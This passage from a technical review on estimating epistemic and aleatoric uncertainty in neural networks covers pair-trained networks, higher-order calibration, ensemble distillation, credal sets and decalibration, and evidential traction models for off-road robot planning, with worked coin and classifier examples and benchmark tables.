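| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Sensoy's method | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

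The ensemble's predicted variance was the same in both versions, although its actual error nearly tripled. The networks trained on pairs estimated their error much more accurately. Sensoy's method understated its squared error by a factor of eight in the first version and more than thirteen in the second. Part of that gap comes from poor predictions of the annotators' choices, since the method's accuracy was 88.5%, against 93% or more for the others. Other settings might have improved those predictions. The methods not trained on pairs also received both labels, as separate training examples, so extra data does not explain the advantage of training on pairs.

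The pair-trained networks sometimes overfitted this small data set and gave negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty to discourage them.

Comparing predictions before and after cheating also works for tasks with many possible answers. Johnson and colleagues divide the probability the network gives an answer before it is shown that answer by the probability it gives afterwards. A ratio of 1 means that the network gains no information from the first answer. They trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the ratio for "That's an even number" was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected for a statement that is true of half the digits.

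If the network is calibrated, the share of its answers that the true process would never give is at most one minus the average ratio. This bound usually held in the test. However, some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated network, and a few exceeded 10,000.

In a simulated navigation task, they trained another network on pairs of expert routes to a goal. A shortcut crossed a frozen lake with one unsafe patch, which the experts could always see but the network could see only half the time. The patch was in the same place for both routes in a pair. When the network could not see the patch, a rule that rejected routes with low ratios chose routes around the lake. This is a small proof of concept, but the network learned to avoid the danger without seeing any unsafe routes in training.

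### Calibration from k labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from two labels to any number k. Its example is a classifier that gives a 50% probability that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. Either all the scans with this prediction are ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not. Labels from two independent doctors for each scan distinguish these cases, as two tosses do for the coins.

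A network is higher-order calibrated if its second-order prediction equals the distribution of the true probability vectors across the group of inputs that receive that prediction. Nobody can check this directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a version for k labels. They call k independent labels of one input a snapshot and record the share of each class in the snapshot. A network is kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts the distribution of these shares within each group. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration.

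Theorem 3.4 bounds what the network can still get wrong. If its predicted distribution of snapshots is within ε of the right one, its distribution of probability vectors is within

ε + (number of classes)/(2√k).

Both errors are Wasserstein distances, where the distance between two probability vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. With two classes, 100 labels per input add at most 0.1, equivalent to 0.05 in the probability of heads. Halving this bound takes 400 labels. With ten classes, 50 labels per input give a bound of 0.71, compared with a largest possible distance of 2, and a bound of 0.1 requires 2,500 labels.

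Far fewer labels are enough for some purposes. In the two-class case, k labels determine the first k moments of the distribution, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on. Two labels therefore give the variance and the average of 4θ(1 − θ), a measure of aleatoric uncertainty that Ahdritz and colleagues call Brier entropy. This average equals twice the share of label pairs that differ, so it is 1 for the ambiguous scans and 0 for the clear ones. Estimating Shannon entropy, the kind used in mutual information, takes more labels.

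An existing classifier can be calibrated in this way without retraining. The user groups inputs by the classifier's prediction, collects snapshots for each group, and uses the recorded shares as the second-order prediction for every input in that group. With two classes and k = 2, the guarantee in Theorem 3.6 requires about 1,000 snapshots per group to keep the error ε within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With ten classes, it requires about 8,200 for k = 2 and 12.8 million for k = 10.

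Ahdritz and colleagues also tested the procedure on CIFAR-10H. They used half of the photographs for calibration and divided them into 100 groups based on the most likely class and its probability. The groups averaged about 50 photographs, far fewer than the theorem requires. Even so, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, with a clear benefit beyond k = 2. The photographs with the largest epistemic share mostly showed objects from unusual angles or in close crops, which people identified easily. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

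### Averages over inputs that the network treats alike

Under higher-order calibration, the reported aleatoric uncertainty equals the group's average true aleatoric uncertainty, and the reported epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence of the true probability vectors from the group's mean. A user can also construct a set that has, for example, a 90% probability of containing the true probability vector of a random member of the group. In the coin example, the conformal set was "heads or tails" whatever the forecaster knew. A higher-order set would contain only probabilities of heads near one half for a group of fair coins, and only the probabilities 0 and 1 for a mix of two-headed and two-tailed coins.

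These statements all apply to a group of inputs, not to a particular one. The 90% is the coverage across the group. For a given scan, the true probability either lies in the set or does not. As with conformal sets, coverage can be much lower for a rare kind of input.

A calibrated network can also be uninformative. A network that gives every X-ray the same second-order prediction is perfectly calibrated if that prediction matches the whole population of scans. The epistemic uncertainty it reports is correct, because the network cannot distinguish between the scans, but the value is the same for every scan and so cannot be used to rank them.

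This uncertainty also does not always fall with more data. In the frozen-lake task, the position of the patch is missing from half of the inputs, so the variance remains however many routes the network is trained on. By the definition used so far, this variance is aleatoric for that model, because more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Training on pairs of labels counts it as epistemic, because the patch is in the same position for both labels. What counts as epistemic therefore depends on what the person collecting the data holds fixed between the two labels.

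The guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open the question of out-of-distribution detection.

### Learning from the predictions of many models

The other way to avoid the negative results is distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the predictions of many others, such as 100 classifiers. The second-order network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the density that this distribution assigns to each classifier's probability vector. This is the ordinary log loss with probability vectors in place of labels, so it is strictly proper. With enough models, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the distribution that the models' predictions come from, provided a Dirichlet can represent it.

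Suppose five models give heads probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average loss is −0.57 for Beta(6, 6), 0 for the uniform distribution and about 48 for Beta(600, 600). (Losses can be negative because densities can exceed 1.) Beta(6, 6) has the lowest loss of the three, and its standard deviation, 0.139, is close to the 0.141 of the five predictions. The trainer influences this width by choosing how the models differ, rather than choosing it through λ as in belief matching.

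Shen and colleagues compared three ways to produce the models:

- ensemble distribution distillation, which copies a deep ensemble of 100 networks;
- dropout distillation, which copies 100 dropout passes through one network;
- their own bootstrap distillation, which trains 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the training data.

The table gives the AUROC of mutual information, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with belief matching for comparison.

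| Method | SVHN | FMNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| Dropout distillation | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 87.8 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 | 94.9 |
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 94.3 |

On CIFAR-10, bootstrap distillation is barely better than belief matching, which needs only one network. Distillation has a clearer benefit on CIFAR-100, where ensemble distillation averaged 75.7% and belief matching 70.6%. Shen and colleagues report that bootstrap distillation also did well there. Dropout distillation averaged only 58.8% on CIFAR-100 and ranked corrupted images the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 31.6%, so distillation does not help if the predictions it copies are a poor guide to uncertainty.

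More importantly, the epistemic uncertainty from bootstrap distillation fell steadily as the training set grew, while with belief matching it stayed almost constant. Shen and colleagues conclude that their method quantifies epistemic uncertainty faithfully. As with F-EDL, the fall alone does not show that the estimated amount of uncertainty is correct.

The amount of uncertainty this method reports is doubtful because Shen and colleagues draw their 80% subsets without replacement, unlike the standard bootstrap. The subsets overlap heavily, so the models' predictions vary too little. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads has a standard deviation of 0.005 across fresh data sets, but only 0.0025 across random 80% subsets of one data set. Subsets of half the data would give the correct standard deviation for the coin. A neural network is more complicated, and randomness in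 training adds to the spread, but the method does not correct its scale.

A distilled network needs only a single pass to make a prediction, but the 100 networks it copies have to be trained first. Hofman and colleagues needed 3 hours to train one ImageNet network, so at that rate training 100 would take about 300 hours. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 models and found that detection improved as the number grew, especially on CIFAR-100. Distillation also needs a schedule that softens the models' predictions at first, which they describe as the key to smooth training.

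### Errors that the copy inherits

A strictly proper loss is lowest when the predictor matches the models' disagreement exactly, so even a perfectly trained predictor has the models' faults, including low uncertainty where they all make the same error. Pairs of labels for the same input would reveal this error, because they come from the process that generates the data.

The problem is worse far from the training data. Shen and colleagues assume that, as the data grow, the models' predictions come to agree on familiar inputs and continue to differ on unfamiliar ones, but ordinary training does not ensure that they differ. Even where they do, the final network may not learn the difference, because its loss covers only the training inputs. Its output far from those inputs is an extrapolation, as with any other evidential network.

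The trainer can reduce this second problem by also training the network on the models' predictions for unlabelled inputs, including unusual ones, because the distillation loss contains no labels. Bootstrap distillation gets some of this benefit without extra inputs. Each training image is missing from about 20 of the 100 subsets, so some of the predictions the network learns to copy come from models that were not trained on that image. This may help to explain the good results.

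### Where repeated outcomes are available

The simplest way to get repeated labels is to have several people label the same photograph, and many data sets already contain such labels. A network trained on them learns to predict what annotators say. If doctors share a mistaken habit in deciding which broken bones need a cast, a network calibrated to their labels will reproduce it, and its calibration doesn't show whether a particular bone needed one.

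Another source of repeated labels is a large model that someone wants to compress into a smaller one, since the large model can answer the same question any number of times. In a comment on Jessica's post about the missing ground truth for second-order predictions, a co-author of the higher-order calibration paper said that the true probabilities can be estimated with either source. That is right, but the ground truth this provides is how the probabilities vary across a group of inputs, which is different from a forecaster's state of knowledge about one of them.

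Many outcomes happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give health outcomes as an example, because each patient has only one. The same is usually true of physical systems. A robot can return to roughly the same position, but its battery has drained and the ground has changed, which affects what happens next.

Repeated runs from the same state would be useful for a dynamics model, because multiplying the errors from two runs also works for numerical outcomes. Suppose the model's prediction of a position is off by 0.2 cm and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The average squared error on single outcomes is 1.04, most of it noise. The average product of the errors from two runs is 0.04, which is the model's own squared error. Estimating this product with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 2,700 pairs of runs, and the estimate is only an average over the starting states.

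Runs from nearby states are a weaker substitute. The expected product of their residuals is the model's error at one state times its error at the other. If the model is 0.2 cm too high at one and 0.2 cm too low at the other, the product is −0.04 cm², which lowers the average and hides the error. The method therefore works only if the model's error changes little between the two states.

A simulator avoids these difficulties because an engineer can reset it to exactly the same state and rerun it with new random noise thousands of times. The resulting pairs measure how far the learned model is from the simulator, but not how far the simulator is from the robot.

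## Credal predictors: a set of distributions instead of a distribution over them

Most training data contain only one outcome per input, and no loss on single outcomes can reward the right amount of second-order uncertainty. Credal predictors represent ignorance with a set of plausible distributions, called a credal set, instead of a distribution over distributions. This does not solve the problem by itself, because a network could learn the size of its sets from the same kind of loss. But a set can also come from a statistical rule that compares each candidate distribution with the data, and such a rule gives sensible answers for the coin.

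### Lower and upper probabilities

A credal set gives each event a lower probability, which is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to the event, and an upper probability, which is the largest. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, illustrate this with three distributions over five classes.

| Distribution | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
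|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The credal set contains these three distributions and all their mixtures. A mixture never gives an event a probability outside the range given by the distributions it combines, so the three original distributions are enough to find the bounds. Class 1 has a lower probability of 0.5 and an upper probability of 0.7. Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. Classes 1 and 2 have lower probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, but the lower probability that one of the two occurs is 0.8, because no single distribution gives both classes their lowest values.

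Every distribution in the set gives classes 1, 2 and 3 a combined probability of at least 0.9. The answer "class 1, 2 or 3" is therefore correct with probability at least 0.9 if the true distribution is in the set. Otherwise, this bound is not guaranteed.

The two bounds correspond to betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a coin lands heads. A cautious forecaster whose credal set runs from 0.22 to 0.78 would buy the ticket for less than 22p, sell it for more than 78p, and refuse to trade at any price in between. A forecaster whose set runs from 0.49 to 0.51 would refuse only between 49p and 51p. Both might give 1/2 if asked for a single probability, even though they would trade at different prices.

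### Scoring the size of a set

For two classes, the width of the interval is an obvious score of epistemic uncertainty. The volume of the set is a natural extension to more classes, but it can be zero even when the distributions disagree completely. With three classes, for example, a distribution certain of class 1 and another certain of class 2 span a line, which has zero area. Fewer than K distributions over K classes always span a set of zero volume, so an ensemble of five networks on a ten-class problem would always score zero. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that volume is of limited use with many classes.

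Entropy can also be used to score uncertainty. The highest entropy of any distribution in the set measures total uncertainty, the lowest measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference is taken as the epistemic part. González-García and colleagues object that this difference is only a remainder, with no clear meaning of its own. The difference also depends heavily on where the set lies. For a coin's probability of heads, the intervals from 0.45 to 0.55 and from 0.05 to 0.15 are equally wide, but their entropy differences are 0.007 and 0.323 bits.

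The generalised Hartley measure instead counts how many classes remain possible, using a weight for every group of classes. Ten classes form 1,023 non-empty groups, and each additional class roughly doubles that number, so the measure becomes impractical for problems with many classes.

González-García and colleagues propose scores based on distance. One version uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The scores are:

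- epistemic uncertainty: half the largest distance between any two members of the set;
- aleatoric uncertainty: the range, over all members, of 1 minus the member's largest class probability;
- total uncertainty: 1 minus the largest lower probability of any class.

For a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.22 and 0.78, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.28, the aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0.22 to 0.5, and the total is 0.78. Moving the set without changing its shape does not change the epistemic uncertainty.

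In selective prediction on 59 data sets with at most ten classes, the epistemic score gave an average area under the accuracy–rejection curve of 86.8%, compared with 87.1% for the Hartley measure and 79.5% for the entropy difference. The epistemic score took 0.004 seconds per test set to compute, while the other two took about nine seconds each. The aleatoric score ranked errors better than all three, at 89.2%, as expected if many errors come from noisy labels.

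A score based on a largest distance depends only on the set's extreme members. If nine networks give heads a probability of 0.5 and a tenth gives 0.9, the epistemic score is 0.2, the same as if the ten predictions were spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. González-García and colleagues acknowledge that one badly calibrated network can distort their scores. No score can correct a set that misrepresents which distributions are plausible given the data, so how the set is constructed matters more than which score is used.

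### Keeping every plausible bias

The relative likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, divided by its probability under the best-fitting hypothesis. After five heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting bias is 0.5, and a bias θ has relative likelihood (4θ(1 − θ))⁵. This is 0.42 for a bias of 0.3 and 0.11 for a bias of 0.2. Keeping every bias with a relative likelihood of at least 0.15 gives a set from 0.22 to 0.78, which includes 0.3 but not 0.2.

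| Threshold | 5 heads in 10 | 5,000 heads in 10,000 | Approximate coverage with many tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.497 to 0.503 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.494 to 0.506 | 76% |
| 0.15 | 0.22 to 0.78 | 0.490 to 0.510 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 0.485 to 0.515 | 99.8% |

At every threshold, a thousand times as much data makes the set about 30 times narrower, close to the square root of a thousand. With a threshold of 0.15, the set after ten tosses matches the range within two standard deviations of the mean of the Bayesian posterior, Beta(6, 6).

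The last column follows from a theorem Wilks published in 1938. For a model with one unknown parameter and plenty of data, minus twice the logarithm of the true value's relative likelihood follows a known distribution, so each threshold corresponds to a confidence level. The match is less accurate with little data. For a fair coin tossed ten times, the set at the 0.15 threshold contains the true bias in 89% of experiments.

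The rule needs no prior over biases. Before any tosses, every bias fits equally well, so the set is the whole interval from 0 to 1. After one head, it runs from 0.15 to 1, and after ten heads in a row, from 0.83 to 1. The rule therefore avoids the false certainty of the reference distribution, which for a two-headed coin is a single point even after one toss.

### Sums, averages and the negative results

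This set narrows with more tosses because their log-likelihoods add. At a threshold of 0.15, the set includes a bias only if its log-likelihood over the whole data set is within 1.9 of the maximum. Over ten tosses, biases of 0.4 and 0.5 differ only slightly in log-likelihood, but over 10,000 tosses the difference exceeds that limit. If the limit were instead fixed at 0.19 per toss, which is 1.9 divided by ten tosses, the set would stay at 0.22 to 0.78 however many tosses were added. An evidential loss has this fault because it balances a penalty against an average.

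Switching from distributions to sets leaves the fault in place. For any loss that averages a fixed score over the labels, the best report depends only on the share of heads, whether that report is a distribution or an interval.

A credal predictor can avoid the negative results only if something other than such a loss determines the size of its sets, for example the total likelihood or measured errors on held-out data.

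### Decalibrating a trained classifier

For a neural network, finding every plausible model would mean searching through all settings of its weights. Löhr and colleagues approximated this in 2025 by training an ensemble whose members reach chosen fractions of the best likelihood. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, avoid the retraining. They start with one trained classifier and deliberately make its probabilities worse until the training data no longer support them. The procedure has four steps:

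1. Run the classifier on the training data and record its logits.
2. For one class, add the same number t to that class's logit on every example, and compute how much the total log-likelihood of the labels changes.
3. Find the lowest and highest t for which the relative likelihood stays above the threshold.
4. For a new input, apply these two shifts to the class's logit to get the lower and upper probabilities of the class.

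This takes two small optimisation problems per class, and a new input needs only one forward pass. Suppose a classifier predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the likelihood allows any one class's logit to shift by up to 0.5 in either direction. The intervals are then 0.59 to 0.79, 0.13 to 0.29, and 0.06 to 0.15. The credal set contains every distribution whose probabilities all fall within these intervals.

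The method is exact for the coin because a classifier that receives the same input at every toss learns only one probability, and shifting a logit can produce any probability of heads. After five heads in ten tosses, the logit can shift by up to 1.27 in either direction, which again gives the interval from 0.22 to 0.78.

For a real classifier, the method explores very few alternatives. It finds one pair of shifts per class and applies them to every input. The new probability of a class depends only on its old probability and the shift, so any two inputs with the same softmax output receive the same credal set, and the set adds no information about an input beyond that output. For example, a blurred photograph of a familiar animal and a sharp photograph of an unknown machine would receive the same set if the softmax output for both were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

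The width also depends on how confidently the classifier fits its training data. Suppose a two-class network is trained on 10,000 examples, half from each class, and gives every correct label a probability of 99%. At a threshold of 0.15, a new input with a prediction of 0.5 gets an interval of about 0.45–0.55. If the network instead gives every correct label 99.99%, the interval widens to 0.15–0.85, because shifting the logits then barely affects the training likelihood. Longer training can therefore widen the sets even on the same data.

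In OOD detection tests with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, ensemble-based credal methods had slightly higher AUROCs than decalibration, but they needed around ten networks. Hofman and colleagues stress that decalibration also works on models that users cannot retrain. They applied it to TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables that learns from examples in its input, and to CLIP, which matches images with descriptions. CLIP misclassified a photograph of a ship in a dry dock, and decalibration gave wide intervals to "ship", "truck" and "automobile". With TabPFN, they used the credal uncertainty to choose further examples, but compared this only with random choice. Since the credal set is a function of the softmax output, a simple rule based on that output might have worked just as well.

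The likelihoods for CLIP come from the CIFAR-10 training images because its original training data was unavailable. On these images, a shifted version of CLIP may fit better than the unshifted model. The threshold for alternatives is still relative to the unshifted model's likelihood, and it no longer corresponds to a confidence level.

### Sets whose width a setting determines

Caprio and colleagues build an interval evidential classifier from one posterior network, an evidential design that computes evidence from the density of learned features. They use only the network's average prediction. For a target of 95%, they find the smallest group of classes whose probabilities sum to at least 95%, then widen the prediction into a credal set until the group's lower probability is exactly 95%. If the prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.08, 0.02), the group contains the first three classes, whose probabilities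 sum to 0.98. After widening, the probability of class 1 ranges from 0.47 to 0.86.

The width therefore depends only on the prediction and the target, which causes a problem for the coin. If the prediction for heads is 0.951, "heads" is enough to reach 95%, and the credal interval runs from 0.950 to 0.952. If the prediction is 0.949, the group must contain both outcomes, whose combined probability is 1. No amount of widening can lower that to 95%, so the formula gives infinite widening and an interval from 0 to 1. A fair coin would have this interval after any number of tosses.

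Such cases may explain the method's average epistemic scores, which Caprio and colleagues report as about 4 × 10¹⁵ on handwritten digits and 4 × 10¹⁶ on CIFAR-10. Another flaw is that the score uses the variance of the class number, so it depends on how the classes are numbered, which is arbitrary. An even split between classes 1 and 10 has a variance of 20.25, while one between classes 1 and 2 has a variance of 0.25.

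*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) derives the width of the credal set from the labels. If 70% of annotators call a photograph a cat, the training target is the set of all distributions that give "cat" at least 70%. The network has two output layers on one shared body. One layer minimises the loss under the worst distribution in the target set, and the other minimises it under the best. The predicted credal set consists of the two outputs and all mixtures between them, and computing it takes a single forward pass.

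For one repeated photograph, the pessimistic layer's best output gives "cat" 70% and divides the rest equally among the other classes, while the optimistic layer's best output gives "cat" 100%. The distance between these outputs is 0.3 whether ten annotators voted or ten thousand. Wang and Chau present this distance as uncertainty about how to interpret the annotations, separate from the uncertainty due to limited data. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the target set contains the true distribution, but the annotators' share for the leading class will often exceed its true probability by chance, and the set then excludes the true distribution.

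*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops random-set networks, which assign degrees of belief to groups of classes as well as to single ones. For example, a network might assign 0.5 to "cat", 0.4 to "cat or dog" without splitting it between the two, and 0.1 to "any class". The probability of "cat" then lies between 0.5 and 1, and the probability of "dog" between 0 and 0.5. The width of such an interval serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

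This is an intuitive way to express partial ignorance, but the width of the credal set depends on the loss. Suppose the training target for a group of classes is 1 if it contains the label and 0 otherwise, and a proper scoring rule scores each group separately. The best belief in "cat or dog" is then the probability that the label is one of the two. That equals the belief in "cat" plus the belief in "dog", so no belief is left assigned to the pair as a whole. The same holds for every group, so the credal set shrinks to a single distribution, however few examples there are. Any width under this loss would come from imperfect training or from extra terms added to the loss.

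### Ensembles and sets of priors

A credal ensemble trains several networks and forms a set of distributions from their predictions. The "credal wrapper" keeps the lowest and highest probability of each class, while other versions take all mixtures of the predictions. These methods need a pass through every network. They don't use a second-order loss, because each network is an ordinary classifier.

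The width then measures how much the networks disagree, which need not match the uncertainty that remains given the data. If ten networks train on the same ten tosses with five heads, each learns a probability of 0.5, and the credal set is a single point. Training each network on a different bootstrap sample would restore some of the missing spread. The width also tends to grow with the number of networks, even when the data stay the same. If the predictions varied like independent draws from a Gaussian, three networks would span 1.7 standard deviations on average, ten would span 3.1 and a hundred would span 5.0.

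The credal evidential classifier of Caprio and colleagues is an ensemble of this kind, made up of posterior networks. With three networks trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 78.0% for detecting house numbers, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary ensemble of three posterior networks and 75.0% for a single network. Shen and colleagues obtained 94.4% with one posterior network on the same pair of data sets, so these baselines may be weak.

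The classifier also abstains if an upper bound on its total uncertainty is too close to the maximum. That bound includes the logarithm of the number of networks, so, as Caprio and colleagues note, the method always abstains when there are at least as many networks as classes. On a two-class problem such as the coin, two networks would be enough to make it always abstain.

Credal Bayesian networks start from several priors instead of one and update each of them on the data. They must keep the spread of each posterior as well as its average, as the coin example shows. If the priors are all the Beta distributions whose two parameters add up to 2, the posterior averages range from 0.417 to 0.583 after five heads in ten tosses, and from 0.4999 to 0.5001 after 5,000 heads in 10,000. The second range is tiny because the choice of prior no longer matters much, but each posterior still has a standard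 deviation of 0.005. Versions that sample many predictions from each posterior include this spread, but they require running many networks.

### Conformalised credal sets

Javanmardi and colleagues showed in 2024 that split conformal calibration can also produce credal sets. It requires calibration examples whose true distributions are at least approximately known. The error score is the distance between the predicted and true distributions, and the credal set for a new input contains every distribution within the threshold distance of the prediction. With a 90% target, the set contains the input's true distribution with probability at least 90% if the input is exchangeable with the calibration examples.

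This guarantee is about the unknown probabilities, unlike the usual conformal guarantee about the next label. Prediction takes one pass. If the threshold distance is 0.15, a prediction of 0.5 for heads becomes the interval from 0.35 to 0.65. Every input gets the same radius, so these sets cannot rank inputs by epistemic uncertainty. Dividing each distance by a rough uncertainty estimate would let the radius vary while keeping the guarantee. Calibration would correct the estimate's overall scale, but not errors in its relative size across inputs.

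The 90% is an average over inputs, so coverage can be lower for some of them. In the probly benchmark, Hofman and colleagues measured how often this happens with ordinary conformal sets of labels, using data with several annotators per example. On one such data set, four conformal methods had average coverage of about 90%, but only 74% to 79% of inputs had a set that contained at least 90% of the probability. On synthetic data, the figure was 61% to 64%.

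The table compares the constructions by cost and by their behaviour on a fair coin.

| Construction | Passes per prediction | What determines the width | With more tosses of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | several | likelihood threshold | narrows |
| Decalibration | one | likelihood threshold and fit to the training data | narrows |
| Interval evidential classifier | one | target level and point prediction | stays at 0 to 1 |
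| Pessimistic and optimistic layers | one | imprecision of the labels | unchanged if label shares are unchanged |
| Random-set network | one | learned beliefs in groups of classes | depends on the loss |
| Credal ensemble on shared data | several | disagreement between networks | a point throughout |
| Credal Bayesian network with posterior samples | several | priors and data | narrows |
| Conformalised credal set | one | errors on calibration examples | narrows only if those errors fall |

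### Coverage against set size

Researchers can test credal sets directly on data with many annotators per example. The share of annotators who chose each class stands in for the true distribution, and coverage is the fraction of inputs whose credal set contains that distribution. A predictor that always outputs the set of all distributions has perfect coverage, so researchers also report efficiency, which is 1 minus the average width of the class intervals. For the coin, the set from 0.22 to 0.78 has an efficiency of 0.44, and the set from 0.49 to 0.51 has an efficiency of 0.98.

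In the decalibration study, Hofman and colleagues trained networks on single labels and tested them on two such data sets. One was CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels per photograph. Decalibration gave higher coverage there for the same set size than the credal wrapper, the credal Bayesian network and a network that outputs intervals directly. It also beat the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and roughly matched it at medium coverage.

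The other data set was ChaosNLI, in which annotators judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. Decalibration performed much like the best ensemble methods on this data set. Each of those methods could reach only high or only low coverage, while changing decalibration's threshold let it reach almost the whole range. The probly benchmark found the same general trade-off on CIFAR-10H, where larger sets gave higher coverage.

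These tests assess faithful uncertainty much more directly than OOD detection does, because they check the sets against probabilities. One limit is that when all 50 annotators agree on a photograph, the recorded distribution gives one class a probability of exactly 1, even though fifty unanimous labels are compatible with any probability above 0.96 at the 0.15 threshold. Softmax also never outputs exactly 1, so rounding can determine whether such a photograph counts as covered.

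A good trade-off between coverage and set size also doesn't guarantee a correct confidence level. A method can have the best trade-off while its threshold of 0.15 gives coverage far from 95%. The user would then have to choose the threshold by measuring coverage on annotated data, which is a form of calibration.

On the standard ranking tasks, the probly benchmark suggests that using a set matters less than how the underlying networks were obtained. For selective prediction on ImageNet, some credal sets and some second-order distributions beat an ordinary network. For OOD detection, a relative-likelihood ensemble and a deep ensemble both clearly beat the ordinary network. In active learning on CIFAR-10, credal ensembles did well mainly because they made better predictions. Even with new examples chosen at random, they matched an ordinary network whose examples were chosen carefully.

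### Thresholds, wide sets and large networks

A user must choose the likelihood threshold, just as they must choose the penalty weight λ in an evidential loss. In the coin example, a fixed threshold keeps roughly the same coverage as data accumulate, while a fixed λ is right for only one sample size. The sets are also nested, so a user can compute several and see how far a decision depends on the threshold. Decalibration lets them do this with little computation. For a large network, however, nobody has shown that a given threshold corresponds to a given coverage, because Wilks's theorem assumes a simple enough model and plenty of data.

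Another objection is that a set containing every plausible probability may be too wide to use. A network can be flexible enough to change its output on one new photograph without changing it on any training example. Every probability for that photograph is then compatible with the best possible likelihood, so the full relative-likelihood set runs from 0 to 1, regardless of the threshold or the amount of training data. This range is correct if nothing connects the new photograph with the training examples. A narrower set requires an assumption about how similar inputs relate, such as a limit on how quickly the probabilities can change. The coin example required no prior over biases, but for a network the choice of plausible models has much the same influence as a prior.

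In practice, the computed sets are often too narrow. An ensemble samples only a few of the plausible models, and decalibration shifts only single logits. Hofman and colleagues note that networks trained for different likelihood levels also tend to cluster near the best-fitting one. When the search misses plausible models, the set is too narrow by an unknown amount. It is still reasonable to prefer an incomplete set to a single distribution when the set guides a decision to ask for help. But an incomplete set is not enough when it serves as a bound, as in models that replace each transition probability with an interval, because the error bound must hold for the true system, which the search may have missed.

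## Evidential models of motion and terrain in robots and control

A robot driving through a forest can use an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to avoid ground unlike any it has driven on or, while it is still learning, to visit such ground and collect data. It can also use the estimate to calculate how far it might stray from its planned path. For avoidance and exploration, the estimate only has to rank places or actions by uncertainty, but to bound the robot's deviation from its path, the size of the estimate must also be accurate.

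*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) uses an evidential network to predict traction in off-road driving, the ratio of a robot's actual speed to the speed its controller commands. Traction is 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and 0 when it is stuck. The network takes a patch of a map showing the height and type of the ground, such as grass or mulch. For both forward motion and turning, it outputs a probability for each of a fixed list of traction values. Two patches of tall grass can look identical but slow a robot by very different amounts, so the right prediction may have one peak at high traction and another at low traction.

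### From a Dirichlet distribution to a simulated path

The model computes a patch's total evidence from the density of its learned features, as in the natural posterior network, and divides that total among the traction values in proportion to their predicted probabilities.

For example, suppose traction can be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with predicted probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and total evidence of 27. Dividing the evidence according to these probabilities and adding the usual starting count of one per value gives Dirichlet parameters of (6.4, 3.7, 19.9) and mean probabilities of 0.213, 0.123 and 0.663. The planner uses these to compute the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The worst 40% of outcomes have an average traction of 0.35, compared with 0.68 for all outcomes. If the robot is commanded to move at 2 metres per second for a tenth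 of a second, it moves 7 cm in the simulation instead of 20 cm. The program then looks up the ground at the new position and repeats the calculation for the next step.

In most of the experiments, the planner simulates 1,024 candidate sequences of commands in this way and favours those that reach the goal soonest. The robot carries out the start of the plan, then plans again from its new position, a method called model predictive control.

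The simulated path depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. In the example, the probability of the lowest traction has a standard deviation of 0.07. If that probability were two standard deviations higher, the worst-case traction would be 0.14 instead of 0.35, but the simulated path does not reflect this possibility. Cai and colleagues intend the worst-case average to deal with aleatoric uncertainty.

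The method handles epistemic uncertainty separately, by comparing the density at each patch with the densities in the training data. If the density is below a chosen threshold, the method treats the patch as unfamiliar and penalises paths that cross it. This step uses only the order of the densities. Multiplying all the evidence by 100 would leave the same patches unfamiliar, and would change the worst-case traction in the example only from 0.35 to 0.40. The robot can therefore drive well even if the scale of its evidence is badly wrong, so good driving doesn't indicate that the scale is right.

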